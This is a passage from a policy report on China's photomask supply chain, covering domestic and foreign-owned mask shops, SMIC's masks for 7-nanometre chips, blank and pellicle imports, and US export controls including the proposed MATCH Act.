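Optical tools for inspecting masks fall under a different code, 9031.41, which also covers tools for inspecting wafers. Customs officers would therefore count Guanshi's mask writers and its optical inspection tools in separate categories, and the inspection category would consist mostly of equipment for chip fabs. Blanks are also hard to isolate because, once coated with resist, they usually count as unexposed photographic plates, a group that includes products unrelated to chips.

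The annual totals also depend on a few expensive machines. The three that Guanshi had not yet formally accepted at the end of 2025 cost 389 million yuan, or about 130 million each. One or two such deliveries could double a small exporting country's figure for the year. Delivery times are long, so a rise in 2024 might reflect orders from 2022, before most of the new controls existed.

Totals for all chip equipment have the same weakness. *The Export Control Loophole Fueling China's Chip Production* (2025), from the American think tank CNAS, puts Chinese purchases from the five leading foreign suppliers of chip equipment at $38 billion in 2024, 66 per cent more than in 2022. The increase shows strong demand for chip equipment in general, but mask tools are a small part of this trade, and purchases of them could have fallen without affecting the total much.

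### Independent Chinese mask shops

Chinese companies often announce a new node long before they can sell masks for it. A mask shop usually starts by announcing that its production line is connected, meaning the machines work together and can make a mask. The shop then sends samples to a fab, fixes the faults the fab finds, and waits while the fab tests the masks in its own production. Guanshi estimates that the whole process takes six to nine months, and longer for finer nodes.

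The table shows where the main independent shops stood, using Guanshi's own position in February 2026 and its summary of its competitors' public documents.

| Company | In volume or small-batch production | Next steps |
|---|---|---|
| Guanshi | Some masks at 65 nm and above | 55 nm in customer tests, 40 nm samples, 28 nm tools being set up |
| Newway Photomask | 180 nm, with small batches at 150 and 130 nm | 90 nm samples, 40 nm trial production planned for late 2025 |
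| Qingyi Photomask | 180 nm, with small batches at 150 nm | Development from 130 to 65 nm |
| Longtu Photomask | 130 nm | 90 nm entering production, 65 nm samples |
| Wuxi Disi Microelectronics | 90 nm and above | 40 nm line opened in July 2024, 55 and 40 nm in development |
| Wuxi Zhongwei Mask | 130 nm and above | Building up 40 nm capability |

Some of the competitors' documents date from 2024, so those companies may have advanced since. Guanshi also benefits from appearing to lead, because it is using that lead to attract investors.

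"Volume production" can mean very small sales. By the end of February 2026, Guanshi had sold masks worth 21.9 million yuan, less than 4 per cent of it from 65-nanometre masks. Sales of its phase-shift masks for 193-nanometre light, the kind that matters most for advanced DUV chips, came to less than 80,000 yuan. The company expects to charge an average of 210,000 yuan for each of these masks once the shop is fully running.

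Guanshi's orders were also mainly for simple masks. At the end of 2025 it had orders for 1,215 masks worth 9.26 million yuan, or about 7,600 yuan each. Its plan for the finished shop assumes 12,450 masks a year at an average of about 69,000 yuan. To reach that average, it has to win customers for the finer masks it is still testing.

Its staff have more experience than you would expect from its sales. One deputy general manager has worked on masks for over 35 years, including at TSMC and SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, and the head of processing also worked at both. But the shop had only 125 employees at the end of 2025, of whom 28 were technical staff and 80 were 30 or younger.

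Guanshi cites industry figures showing that Chinese suppliers meet about 10 per cent of the country's demand for chip masks and about 3 per cent for high-end masks. The 3 per cent figure probably excludes masks that chipmakers produce for themselves, because Guanshi also writes that SMIC makes most of its own masks for nodes below 28 nanometres.

### SMIC's masks for 7-nanometre chips

SMIC's output is the best evidence that China can obtain advanced DUV masks. The company produced and sold 7-nanometre chips in 2022 without EUV machines, as Fedasiuk and Torres (2026) note in a report for AEI, an American think tank.

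By one estimate, a 7-nanometre logic chip needs more than 80 lithography steps, and a fab using DUV must double or quadruple the exposures for about a dozen critical layers. If the 80 steps count each of those layers once, doubling twelve layers brings the total to 92, and quadrupling them brings it to 116. Nearly every exposure needs its own mask, so SMIC must have had access to large sets of masks that lined up well enough to make working chips.

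SMIC probably made the critical masks itself. Chipmakers make such masks in-house because the masks are difficult to produce and reveal details of the manufacturing process. No independent Chinese mask shop in the table was close to the required level. SMIC could not have kept producing new designs with old stocks of imported masks, because each design needs its own set.

This evidence is strong but indirect. It doesn't show which mask writers SMIC uses, when it bought them or how many masks it has to discard. It also doesn't show that SMIC could make the same masks without foreign blanks, inspection tools and spare parts.

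SMIC's chip output is a poor guide to the size of its mask shop. According to AEI, Huawei aims to obtain 1.6 million processor dies in 2026 for its AI chips. If each wafer holds 60 dies and 30 per cent of them work, SMIC would need about 89,000 wafers, but it could print them all with a few copies of the same mask set. SMIC most needs a small number of very good masks.

The evidence is weaker for 5-nanometre chips. SMIC is still developing the process, and AEI relays estimates that it costs 40 to 50 per cent more than TSMC's equivalent and that as few as 20 per cent of the chips work. Poor masks could contribute to the low yield, but so could etching faults or misalignment in the lithography machine. SMIC evidently has masks good enough for development work, but it is not known whether they are good enough for profitable production.

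The step from a 28-nanometre mask to a mask for a 7-nanometre chip may also be smaller than it sounds, because both carry patterns near the limit of a single DUV exposure. But the 7-nanometre mask must match the other masks for its layer much more precisely and can have fewer defects. Guanshi's newest writer might still be able to draw some masks for more advanced chips, depending mainly on its placement error, which the company has not disclosed.

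### Foreign-owned mask shops in China

Foreign mask makers also have factories in China. In 2018 Photronics and Japan's Dai Nippon Printing formed a joint venture in Xiamen, with Photronics holding 50.01 per cent, according to Evertiq. Tekscend has a plant in Shanghai. These plants can supply Chinese fabs without sending finished masks across the border.

Guanshi writes that all three parent companies produce masks for 5-nanometre and 3-nanometre chips, including EUV masks. This describes the companies as a whole, so it does not show which nodes their Chinese plants have reached. The parents have several reasons to keep their best equipment outside China, including American limits on supporting advanced Chinese fabs and the risk of losing technology.

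These plants could still matter for advanced chips. Many layers of a 7-nanometre chip have features wide enough to print with masks made on an older process. If SMIC bought those masks from an outside supplier, it could reserve its own mask writers for the critical layers. It has already opened some of its mature-node mask orders to independent shops.

### Blanks and a South Korean purchase

Chinese mask shops depend on foreign blanks as well as foreign machines. Guanshi buys its blanks from established Japanese and South Korean suppliers, and writes that its listed Chinese competitors use mostly the same suppliers. Companies in Changsha have long made simple chromium blanks, but these do not replace the phase-shift blanks that advanced DUV masks require.

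Fusion New Material (聚和材料) is trying to change this. Its main business is conductive paste for solar cells, and it had no previous experience producing mask blanks. In its annual report (聚和材料, 2026), the company cites an estimate that Chinese demand for blanks was worth 2.9 billion yuan in 2024 and will reach 7.6 billion by 2029, and describes domestic supply as low by comparison.

In September 2025 Fusion agreed to buy the photomask blank business of South Korea's SK Enpulse for 68 billion won ($49 million), according to Yicai's *China’s Fusion New Material Gains on Plan to Buy Chip Raw Material*. SK Enpulse moved the business into a new company, LuminaMask, and Fusion bought it together with a South Korean investor.

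The purchase is complete. GMT8 Press' *Aggregate Materials* (2026) reported on 31 March that the parties had met all the conditions and that Fusion had paid 298 million yuan. This was less than the agreed price, which was worth about 350 million yuan when the companies announced the deal. Fusion holds almost 97 per cent of the Chinese company behind the purchase. The transfer of 29 American patent applications was still under way.

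The deal required filings and approvals in both China and South Korea, so the South Korean government had some opportunity to object and evidently did not stop it. It is less clear whether officials reviewed the know-how as a technology export or only the investment. The shared Wassenaar list does not name DUV blanks, which would have made it harder to refuse the transfer under ordinary export controls. South Korea has a separate law to protect industrial technology it considers nationally important, but it is unclear from the announcements whether that law applied.

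The business Fusion bought already had a demanding customer. Noh (2024), in *SK Hynix to procure blank masks from own affiliate*, reported that the memory-chip maker SK Hynix had been buying SK Enpulse's blanks since 2023. SK Enpulse had focused on blanks for 193-nanometre and phase-shift masks, and it was only the second South Korean company, after S&S Tech, to supply chipmakers. SK Hynix had a motive to help SK Enpulse because both belonged to the same business group, but it is unlikely to have risked its own chips on blanks that did not work.

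This is good evidence that the South Korean factory can make usable DUV blanks, but not that anyone can make them in China. Fusion plans to build a factory in Shanghai, where it would have to install coating and inspection equipment, reproduce the process and persuade Chinese fabs to test masks made from the new blanks. Until then, the blanks will have to come from South Korea, although a Chinese company owns the supplier.

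Fusion's ownership of the factory could still help Chinese mask shops. Fusion can send engineers to learn the process and can decide which customers to serve first. If South Korea restricted exports of DUV blanks, Fusion would lose access to the factory's output but keep much of what its engineers had learned.

### Pellicles

Guanshi also imports its pellicles from Japan and South Korea. Its own pellicle technology includes a patented device for removing pellicles and a method for measuring the width of the glue that holds them. These inventions help it mount and replace pellicles, but not make the membrane.

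Pellicles age and need replacing, so a Chinese mask shop still depends on foreign film after it delivers a mask. A Chinese supplier would have to show that its film transmits light evenly and survives long exposure to the laser. Evidence that a fab uses such a film on critical masks is lacking.

### Chinese writers and inspection tools

Chinese companies have announced mask writers, but there is little evidence that mask shops use them for advanced work. CFMEE, a Hefei company best known for laser machines that draw circuit patterns on boards, has announced a laser writer for masks at the 90-nanometre node. It would be roughly equivalent to Mycronic's SLX 3, which foreign suppliers can usually sell to China without a list-based licence. The machine could reduce China's dependence on imports for simple masks, but it would not replace an electron-beam writer on critical layers.

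In August 2025 Chinese media reported that Zhejiang University had developed an electron-beam machine called Xizhi. It reportedly draws lines 8 nanometres wide and positions its beam to within 0.6 nanometres. These figures are similar to those of JEOL's research machines, and Xizhi's developers likewise intend it mainly for drawing directly on wafers. The 0.6-nanometre figure, like the 0.1 nanometres that IMS advertises, is not a placement error measured on a finished mask, and it doesn't show how fast the machine writes.

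Guanshi's purchases are more informative than these announcements. It chose foreign suppliers for all its key equipment, including all six defect inspection tools, even though China's government encourages companies to replace foreign equipment and importing the tools brought long delays and reviews by foreign governments. Guanshi began ordering in early 2023, so its choices mainly reflect what Chinese toolmakers could offer then, and they may have improved since.

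China may make progress on inspection software sooner than on inspection machines. Guanshi is developing a program that sorts the defects found by different makes of inspection machine, and says the project has reached small-scale trials. Such a program can save engineers time and reduce false alarms, but it cannot find defects that the imported machine's optics have missed.

### Masks for the EUV prototype

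In December 2025, Reuters reported that China had built a prototype EUV lithography machine. CNAS cautions that Beijing has overstated breakthroughs in chip equipment before. It also notes that even on the reported timetable, the machine would not be commercially viable before 2030.

The reports focused on the machine, and little is known about its masks. Its developers could test the light source and much of the optics with plain mirrors. They would need at least a simple EUV mask to print a pattern. A test mask, however, is far easier to make than a mask for a processor.

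If a Chinese laboratory could coat EUV blanks with an average of one serious defect per two square centimetres, a full-size mask, with a pattern area of about 137 square centimetres, would contain about 69 defects on average and have practically no chance of being clean. But a test pattern of one square centimetre would have a 61 per cent chance of being clean, and the laboratory could improve those odds by choosing the best spot on the plate. A successful test print would therefore be weak evidence that China can make masks for EUV production.

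At first, the laboratory could also check its mask by printing test wafers instead of using a special inspection tool. That would be too slow for a commercial mask shop.

China would have to develop most of the supply chain itself, because the United States, Japan and the European Union all control EUV blanks, masks, pellicles and inspection tools. Guanshi cites a forecast that Chinese suppliers will still provide less than 5 per cent of the country's most advanced masks, particularly EUV masks, in 2030. That forecast may be too low if the prototype advances quickly. There is no public evidence that any Chinese company makes EUV masks suitable for production.

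### The highest level shown for each item

The table gives the highest level with public evidence. Secret projects may have gone further, especially at SMIC and Huawei.

| Item | Highest level shown | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Masks from SMIC's own shop | Production of 7 nm chips, development of 5 nm | Strong but indirect for 7 nm, weak for 5 nm |
| Masks from independent Chinese shops | Small sales at 65 nm, customer tests at 55 nm | Strong, from sales by node |
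| Masks from foreign-owned shops in China | Local production, node uncertain | Weak |
| Imported mask writers | Delivery of a writer for 28 nm masks | Strong for delivery, none yet for production |
| Imported inspection, measurement and repair tools | Full set for a line making 65 nm masks | Strong |
| Chinese mask writers | Laser writer announced for 90 nm masks, research electron-beam machine | Weak for production use |
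| Chinese mask inspection tools | No proven use on critical masks | Weak |
| DUV blanks | 193 nm phase-shift blanks from a Chinese-owned factory in South Korea | Good for the factory under its previous owner, none for production in China |
| DUV pellicles | Imports from Japan and South Korea | Strong for imports, weak for Chinese production |
| EUV masks, blanks and inspection tools | No production use | None public |

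## What the controls have achieved and whether to tighten them

China has no known EUV masks in production, while SMIC has DUV masks good enough for 7-nanometre chips. The EUV controls could explain the lack of EUV masks, and gaps in the DUV controls could explain SMIC's success, but both results have other plausible causes that affect whether tighter controls would work.

### Why China lacks EUV masks

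A fab has no use for EUV masks without an EUV lithography machine. In July 2019 the United States persuaded the Dutch government to cancel SMIC's licence for one, according to press reports cited in *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls*, a study by the American think tank CSIS. Most of the EUV mask controls date from 2023 or later, so they cannot be the reason China had no EUV masks before then. EUV blanks were on the Wassenaar list earlier, but no Chinese fab had a machine that could use masks made from them.

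China's current lack of production EUV masks is very weak evidence that the mask controls work. If China had a 98 per cent chance of having no such masks under the ban on machines alone, and a 99 per cent chance with the mask controls as well, their absence would be only about 1.01 times as likely with the mask controls (99 ÷ 98). Technical difficulty narrows the difference further, because China would probably have needed years to make good EUV masks anyway.

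Licence applications would be better evidence. If Japan had refused a series of Chinese orders for EUV blanks, it would show that buyers wanted them and could not get them. A lack of applications would suggest little demand, although some buyers may not apply because they expect a refusal.

The effect of the mask controls will be easier to judge if China's prototype EUV machine starts to work reliably. If its developers then have good optics but no clean masks, the controls may well have delayed them. For now the controls are a precaution, and they cost suppliers little because Chinese demand is small.

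### What chip output reveals about DUV masks

SMIC sold 7-nanometre chips in 2022, so the controls had not denied it the DUV masks needed to make them. Later output is harder to interpret. According to *The Lithography Loophole* (Fedasiuk and Torres, 2026), Huawei reportedly shipped 800,000 AI accelerators in 2025, but most used stockpiled wafers that TSMC had made and Huawei had imported before US sanctions took effect. TSMC printed those wafers with its own masks, so they are not evidence about China's masks. Huawei's production in 2026 should be more informative, because the TSMC stock is running out.

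China's low output does not prove a mask shortage either. Fedasiuk and Torres put its production at 1 to 2 per cent of the capacity of the US-led chip industry, but a shortage of masks would mainly delay new designs, because a fab can keep printing wafers with the mask sets it already has.

Lithography machines don't seem to be the bottleneck. By the same estimate, Chinese companies bought about 90 DUV immersion machines in 2024, each able to make up to 2.4 million exposures a year if it never stopped. Together they could make 216 million exposures a year, enough for about 1.9 million wafers at 116 exposures each. Huawei's target for 2026 needs only a small fraction of those wafers, even with low yields. Low yields, memory supply and chip packaging are more likely limits.

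The number of new designs is a better guide to mask supply. Huawei introduced new SMIC-made phone processors in both 2023 and 2024. But even a steady flow of designs requires few mask writers. Ten designs a year at 116 masks each, with half the masks scrapped, would mean writing 2,320 masks. At ten hours per mask, three machines running almost constantly could write them all. The IMS multi-beam writer can write a mask in less time than that. Older shaped-beam writers may take longer, but few machines would still be enough. Controls on writers therefore have to be very tight to stop a single company from making the masks it needs.

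### Why SMIC has the masks it needs

SMIC's first 7-nanometre chips came before the American rules of October 2022, the Japanese controls of 2023 and the Footnote 5 rule of 2024, so they aren't evidence that those measures failed. At the time, the main American restriction on SMIC was its Entity List entry of December 2020. The stricter part of that entry, as quoted by CSIS, covered items "uniquely required" for chips at 10 nanometres and below. A blank or inspection tool that was also used for 28-nanometre chips would not have met that test.

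Stockpiling could explain some of SMIC's later progress. In July 2024 the heads of the Dutch toolmakers ASML and ASM told investors that Chinese customers were struggling to absorb the equipment and parts they had already bought. Neither company makes mask writers, but mask shops had the same reason to buy early.

Several explanations may be partly true. The table shows what evidence would support each one.

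| Explanation for SMIC's DUV masks | Supporting evidence |
|---|---|
| Governments approved sales of mask writers | Licence files that name SMIC as the buyer |
| SMIC bought goods that needed no licence | Recent invoices for foreign blanks and inspection tools |
| SMIC stockpiled supplies and parts | Steady mask output for a year or two after a cut-off, then a fall |
| Chinese companies made substitutes | Chinese writers or inspection tools in use on critical layers |

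Poor masks may contribute to SMIC's low yields on 5-nanometre chips. Engineers who take chips apart could help to test this by measuring the same spot on chips from many wafers. A placement error on a mask recurs on every chip made with that mask, while much of the lithography machine's alignment error varies from wafer to wafer. If the gaps between lines were uneven in the same way on every chip, the masks would be the more likely cause.

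The controls may be making masks for 5-nanometre chips worse or more expensive, but no public evidence separates that effect from the general difficulty of making such chips without EUV.

### Whether controls speed up Chinese substitutes

CSIS points out that China set out to replace foreign suppliers long before the export controls, which critics argue backfire by giving Chinese companies a reason to do so. A 2006 government plan called for self-sufficiency in chip technology, and a 2015 roadmap set targets that included Chinese immersion lithography machines by 2025 and EUV machines by 2030.

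The study also found that research spending by China's eight largest listed toolmakers grew quickly both before and after the United States imposed controls, though somewhat more slowly after 2021. In 2023 Chinese companies supplied 9.6 per cent of the chip equipment that customers in China bought, or 15 per cent by another estimate. China progressed much faster in solar cells and electric cars, where the United States imposed no controls.

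The same study contains some of the best evidence for the critics. In 2018 the United States cut off the telecoms company ZTE from American chips, which alarmed Chinese leaders and companies. The next year, the memory-chip maker YMTC began replacing its American suppliers, with more than 800 people working on the project full-time, although no significant American export controls applied to the company yet. CSIS accepts that controls increased the desire for Chinese tools, but argues that desire is not enough to produce them. The 2022 rules also deprived Chinese toolmakers of foreign parts and expert help.

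A critic could reply that a new toolmaker most needs a committed customer, because it finds many faults only when a fab runs its machines. The study's figures also stop in 2024 and leave out Huawei's toolmaking subsidiaries, where the controls may have had the greatest effect.

The evidence on masks is mixed. Guanshi relied on foreign tools, which suggests that the controls had not yet led to good Chinese alternatives. Fusion may have bought a South Korean blank business partly because it feared future controls, but the growing Chinese market may also have influenced the purchase.

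The balance between denying China a product and hastening a Chinese competitor probably depends on how long a substitute would take to develop. As an illustration, suppose China would need twelve years to develop a good multi-beam writer without controls and eight with them. The controls would deny it such machines for eight years, but a Chinese competitor would arrive four years early. For DUV blanks, the figures might be four years and two, and a stockpile could cover most of the two years. The argument that controls backfire by speeding up Chinese substitutes can therefore be weak for writers and strong for blanks.

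### The etching machines of 2015

American law already has a procedure for dropping controls when buyers can get a comparable product in sufficient quantity from a source that the controls do not restrict. In 2015 the Commerce Department relaxed the control on certain plasma etching machines after concluding that China could supply enough comparable machines itself. The main Chinese maker, AMEC, received an investment from a state chip fund the same year.

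The precedent supports keeping the control on electron-beam mask writers, because no Chinese company has shown that it can supply comparable machines. It gives less support to a new control on simpler laser writers, because a Chinese company has announced such a machine for 90-nanometre masks.

Since the etching decision, the United States has listed newer kinds of etching machine, and a bill introduced in Congress in 2026 named AMEC among the companies that should face comprehensive controls. A government that drops a control on older equipment can still control later generations. But the sales it allows in the meantime may support foreign suppliers or help their Chinese customers progress, and officials have to judge which matters more.

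### What the MATCH Act would cover

Representative Baumgartner introduced that bill, the *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), or MATCH Act, on 2 April. Senator Ricketts introduced the *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026) on 13 April. Baumgartner then offered a rewritten version, the *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). In June he proposed adding another version to the annual defence bill through the *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026).

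Under all four texts, officials would list equipment that China cannot match and would press allies to block its sale throughout China. The table shows how each text treats mask goods.

| | House, 2 April | Senate, 13 April | House, 20 April | House, 16 June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precise mask writers | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| EUV blanks and mask inspection tools | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| DUV blanks and mask inspection tools | Arguable | Arguable | Arguable | Only if officials add them |
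| Deadline for allies | 150 days | 150 days | 240 days | 240 days |
| Possible extension | 90 days | 90 days | 60 days | 60 days |
| Servicing of covered equipment | Policy of denial | Policy of denial | Licence required | Licence required |

The "arguable" entries come from a clause that covers equipment already needing a licence for "any destination in a country of concern". The bills count Russia as such a country, and American exporters need a licence to send Russia any item on the control list. Read literally, the clause therefore covers DUV blanks and inspection tools. The April House text narrows the clause to goods that face a presumption of denial, which would exclude few of those bound for Russia. The sponsors may have meant only China, and the June text drops the clause.

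All four texts also cover 193-nanometre phase-shift masks, because 3B001 lists them. Chinese mask shops could still make these masks from imported blanks if the blanks stay uncontrolled.

The Senate text sets a demanding test for removing equipment from the list. Companies in China and the other countries of concern would have to make enough of it to meet 75 per cent of those countries' demand, and advanced chipmakers elsewhere would have to be at least as willing to use the Chinese machine as the market leader's. For example, if those countries needed 20 mask writers a year, their companies would have to supply 15, at a quality TSMC or Intel would accept.

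### Rules for particular buyers

The act's provisions on facilities may matter more for DUV masks than its equipment list. When the buyer is a "key" facility, the June text would have allies presumptively deny licenses for any item that is, or could be made, subject to American law. Key facilities include Chinese-owned plants that make advanced chips and any SMIC facility. DUV blanks are not on the equipment list, but a Japanese DUV blank for SMIC's mask shop could still fall under the act if its maker used American technology.

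The same provision covers Chinese makers of chipmaking equipment, and the American control list classes masks as equipment. Officials could therefore treat an independent mask shop such as Guanshi as an equipment maker and cut it off from DUV blanks, pellicles and inspection tools, even if it made masks only for older chips. The MATCH Act texts lack the exception for mask making that the Bureau of Industry and Security's end-use rule contains, but Congress could easily add one.

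Existing foreign-owned plants in China would be exempt from the countrywide controls. The first House text and the Senate text exempt only a "fabrication facility", which might not include a mask shop. The later House texts exempt a "manufacturing facility", so a Japanese-owned mask shop in Shanghai would have a better claim to exemption under them.

### How the deadline and servicing rules would work

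Under the June text, officials would begin talks with allies immediately and have 90 days to identify the equipment and facilities that warrant controls. By day 240 they would have to certify that every supplier country had adopted equivalent controls, or name those that had not. The Commerce Department would then extend American law to equipment from the named countries, for example by removing their exemptions or restricting the use of American components. If Japan were named, NuFlare might need an American licence as well as a Japanese one to sell a mask writer to Guanshi.

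If the president signed the act on 31 December 2026, a 150-day deadline would fall on 30 May 2027, and a 90-day extension would move it to 28 August. The 240-day deadline, if not extended, would also fall on 28 August.

A 150-day deadline could be too short for the EU. In 2025 its new list took effect 176 days after member states told the Commission what they had agreed. Japan's 2023 controls took effect only 114 days after it proposed them, but that excludes the time it took to reach agreement with the United States.

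Under the act, the United States would have to reimpose its own controls within 60 days of finding that an ally had weakened its controls through lenient licensing, even if the ally's list matched the American one. Japan currently decides many cases individually, and officials in Washington could object if it approved a mask writer for an older Chinese mask shop.

All four texts define servicing broadly, to include repairs, installation, remote diagnosis, software updates and training. A Japanese engineer who advised a Chinese mask shop by video on adjusting a listed mask writer could need a licence. At a key facility, the requirement would also cover servicing of tools not on the equipment list, such as DUV mask inspection machines. The later House texts require a licence for servicing but give officials more freedom to approve it than the earlier policy of denial did.

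### Where the act stands and who objects

In December 2026 Congress was still deciding whether to include the MATCH Act in the annual defence bill. The full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had already passed their own versions of the bill (Cooper and Burke, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*, 2026). On 3 December Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, signalled support for a group of China chip measures that committee members wanted in the final bill (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026).

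But Senator Ruben Gallego said the act was too broad, needed changes first and might be delayed until the following year, as IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026) reported on 8 December. He still expected enough political support for further restrictions on China.

The Dutch government has formally rejected the US MATCH Act because of its effects on sovereignty and the economy (IO+, *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls*, 2026). Trade minister Sjoerd Sjoerdsma told parliament that the Netherlands "will not be dictated to" and that ASML might lose all its Chinese business (Quell, *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales*, 2026). The EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, said allies should agree on export controls through consultation.

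The act's supporters can reply that it starts with diplomacy and that voluntary coordination has been slow. Fedasiuk and Torres argue that the delay before the Netherlands widened its controls in September 2024 gave Chinese companies about two years to stockpile. Ricketts says keeping advanced equipment out of China is necessary to hold back its domestic chip industry (葉, 2026, *美國會推 MATCH Act 擴大晶片設備禁令 歐盟艾司摩爾首當其衝*).

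Estimates of the commercial cost vary. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) puts the value of ASML sales at risk at up to $9 billion. 葉 cites a JPMorgan estimate that the company would lose 10 per cent of its expected revenue in 2028, about half the share of revenue that now comes from China. Japanese toolmakers such as Tokyo Electron, Nikon and Canon would also be affected. These figures cover chip equipment in general, so they are of little use for estimating the cost of restricting mask tools, a much smaller business.

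China's embassy in Washington said that "arbitrary disruption and damage" to supply chains served no one's interest (Chow (2026), in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). China's own effort to replace foreign equipment weakens that objection. But China can retaliate against suppliers, and Japan's mask companies are more exposed to retaliation than American lawmakers are.

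### Options for masks

Fedasiuk and Torres recommend controlling lithography machines by capability, adopting a presumption of denial for license applications covering all of China, and restricting the servicing of machines already there. The US control-list entry for mask writers already uses performance limits, so the more relevant choices for masks concern supplies, inspection and servicing.

| Option | Leverage over advanced masks | Substitutes | Main cost |
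|---|---|---|---|
| Restrict DUV blanks | Low at first, because stockpiles would last | South Korean factory under Chinese ownership, future production in Shanghai | Disruption to ordinary chips and a larger market for Chinese blanks |
| Restrict DUV mask inspection and placement metrology | Moderate, mainly over new or growing mask shops | Tools already in China, test prints on wafers | Lost sales for American, Japanese and German toolmakers |
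| Restrict servicing and parts for mask writers | Potentially high within a year or two | Stored parts, used machines, local engineers | Disputes with Japan and Austria, damage to shops making older masks |

It would be easy to prepare for a cut-off of blanks by stockpiling them. On the assumptions above, ten designs a year would use about 2,320 blanks, so 7,000 would last three years. Storing parts for mask writers is harder, because a mask shop needs the right parts for each machine and engineers who can install them. If each machine uses one electron source a year, a shop with four NuFlare writers would need about twelve spares for three years, as well as other parts.

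Restrictions on writer parts and servicing look most promising, provided they apply to SMIC and other advanced fabs rather than to every Chinese mask shop. Placement metrology is the next best candidate for restriction because it helps fabs get better results from older writers. Japan and Austria would have to agree to the restrictions on servicing, and Germany to those on metrology. Japan would also need to extend its controls to repair know-how, which its list mostly leaves out.

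However, there is a good argument for waiting. Suppliers learn from service visits which machines a mask shop is using and how heavily, and they can pass on warning signs to their governments. A cut-off would end those visits. Governments could instead require a licence for each visit and approve routine work at older mask shops, which would preserve some of that information and let them refuse licences later.

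### Licence records and limits on AI chip production

If governments agreed to limit the production of AI chips, export licences could help them check one another's claims. These licences record the buyer and stated use of precise mask writers, EUV mask goods and 193-nanometre phase-shift masks that member countries export to China. A bulk licence covering many shipments would provide less detail, and inspectors would need customs or delivery records to confirm that an approved machine had arrived.

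Exports of most DUV blanks, binary masks, laser writers and DUV mask inspection tools create no licence record unless a rule on the buyer or use applies. Masks that a Chinese shop makes for a Chinese fab create none. Licence files could therefore help inspectors find mask shops with advanced writers, but could not help them count the chips made with those shops' masks.
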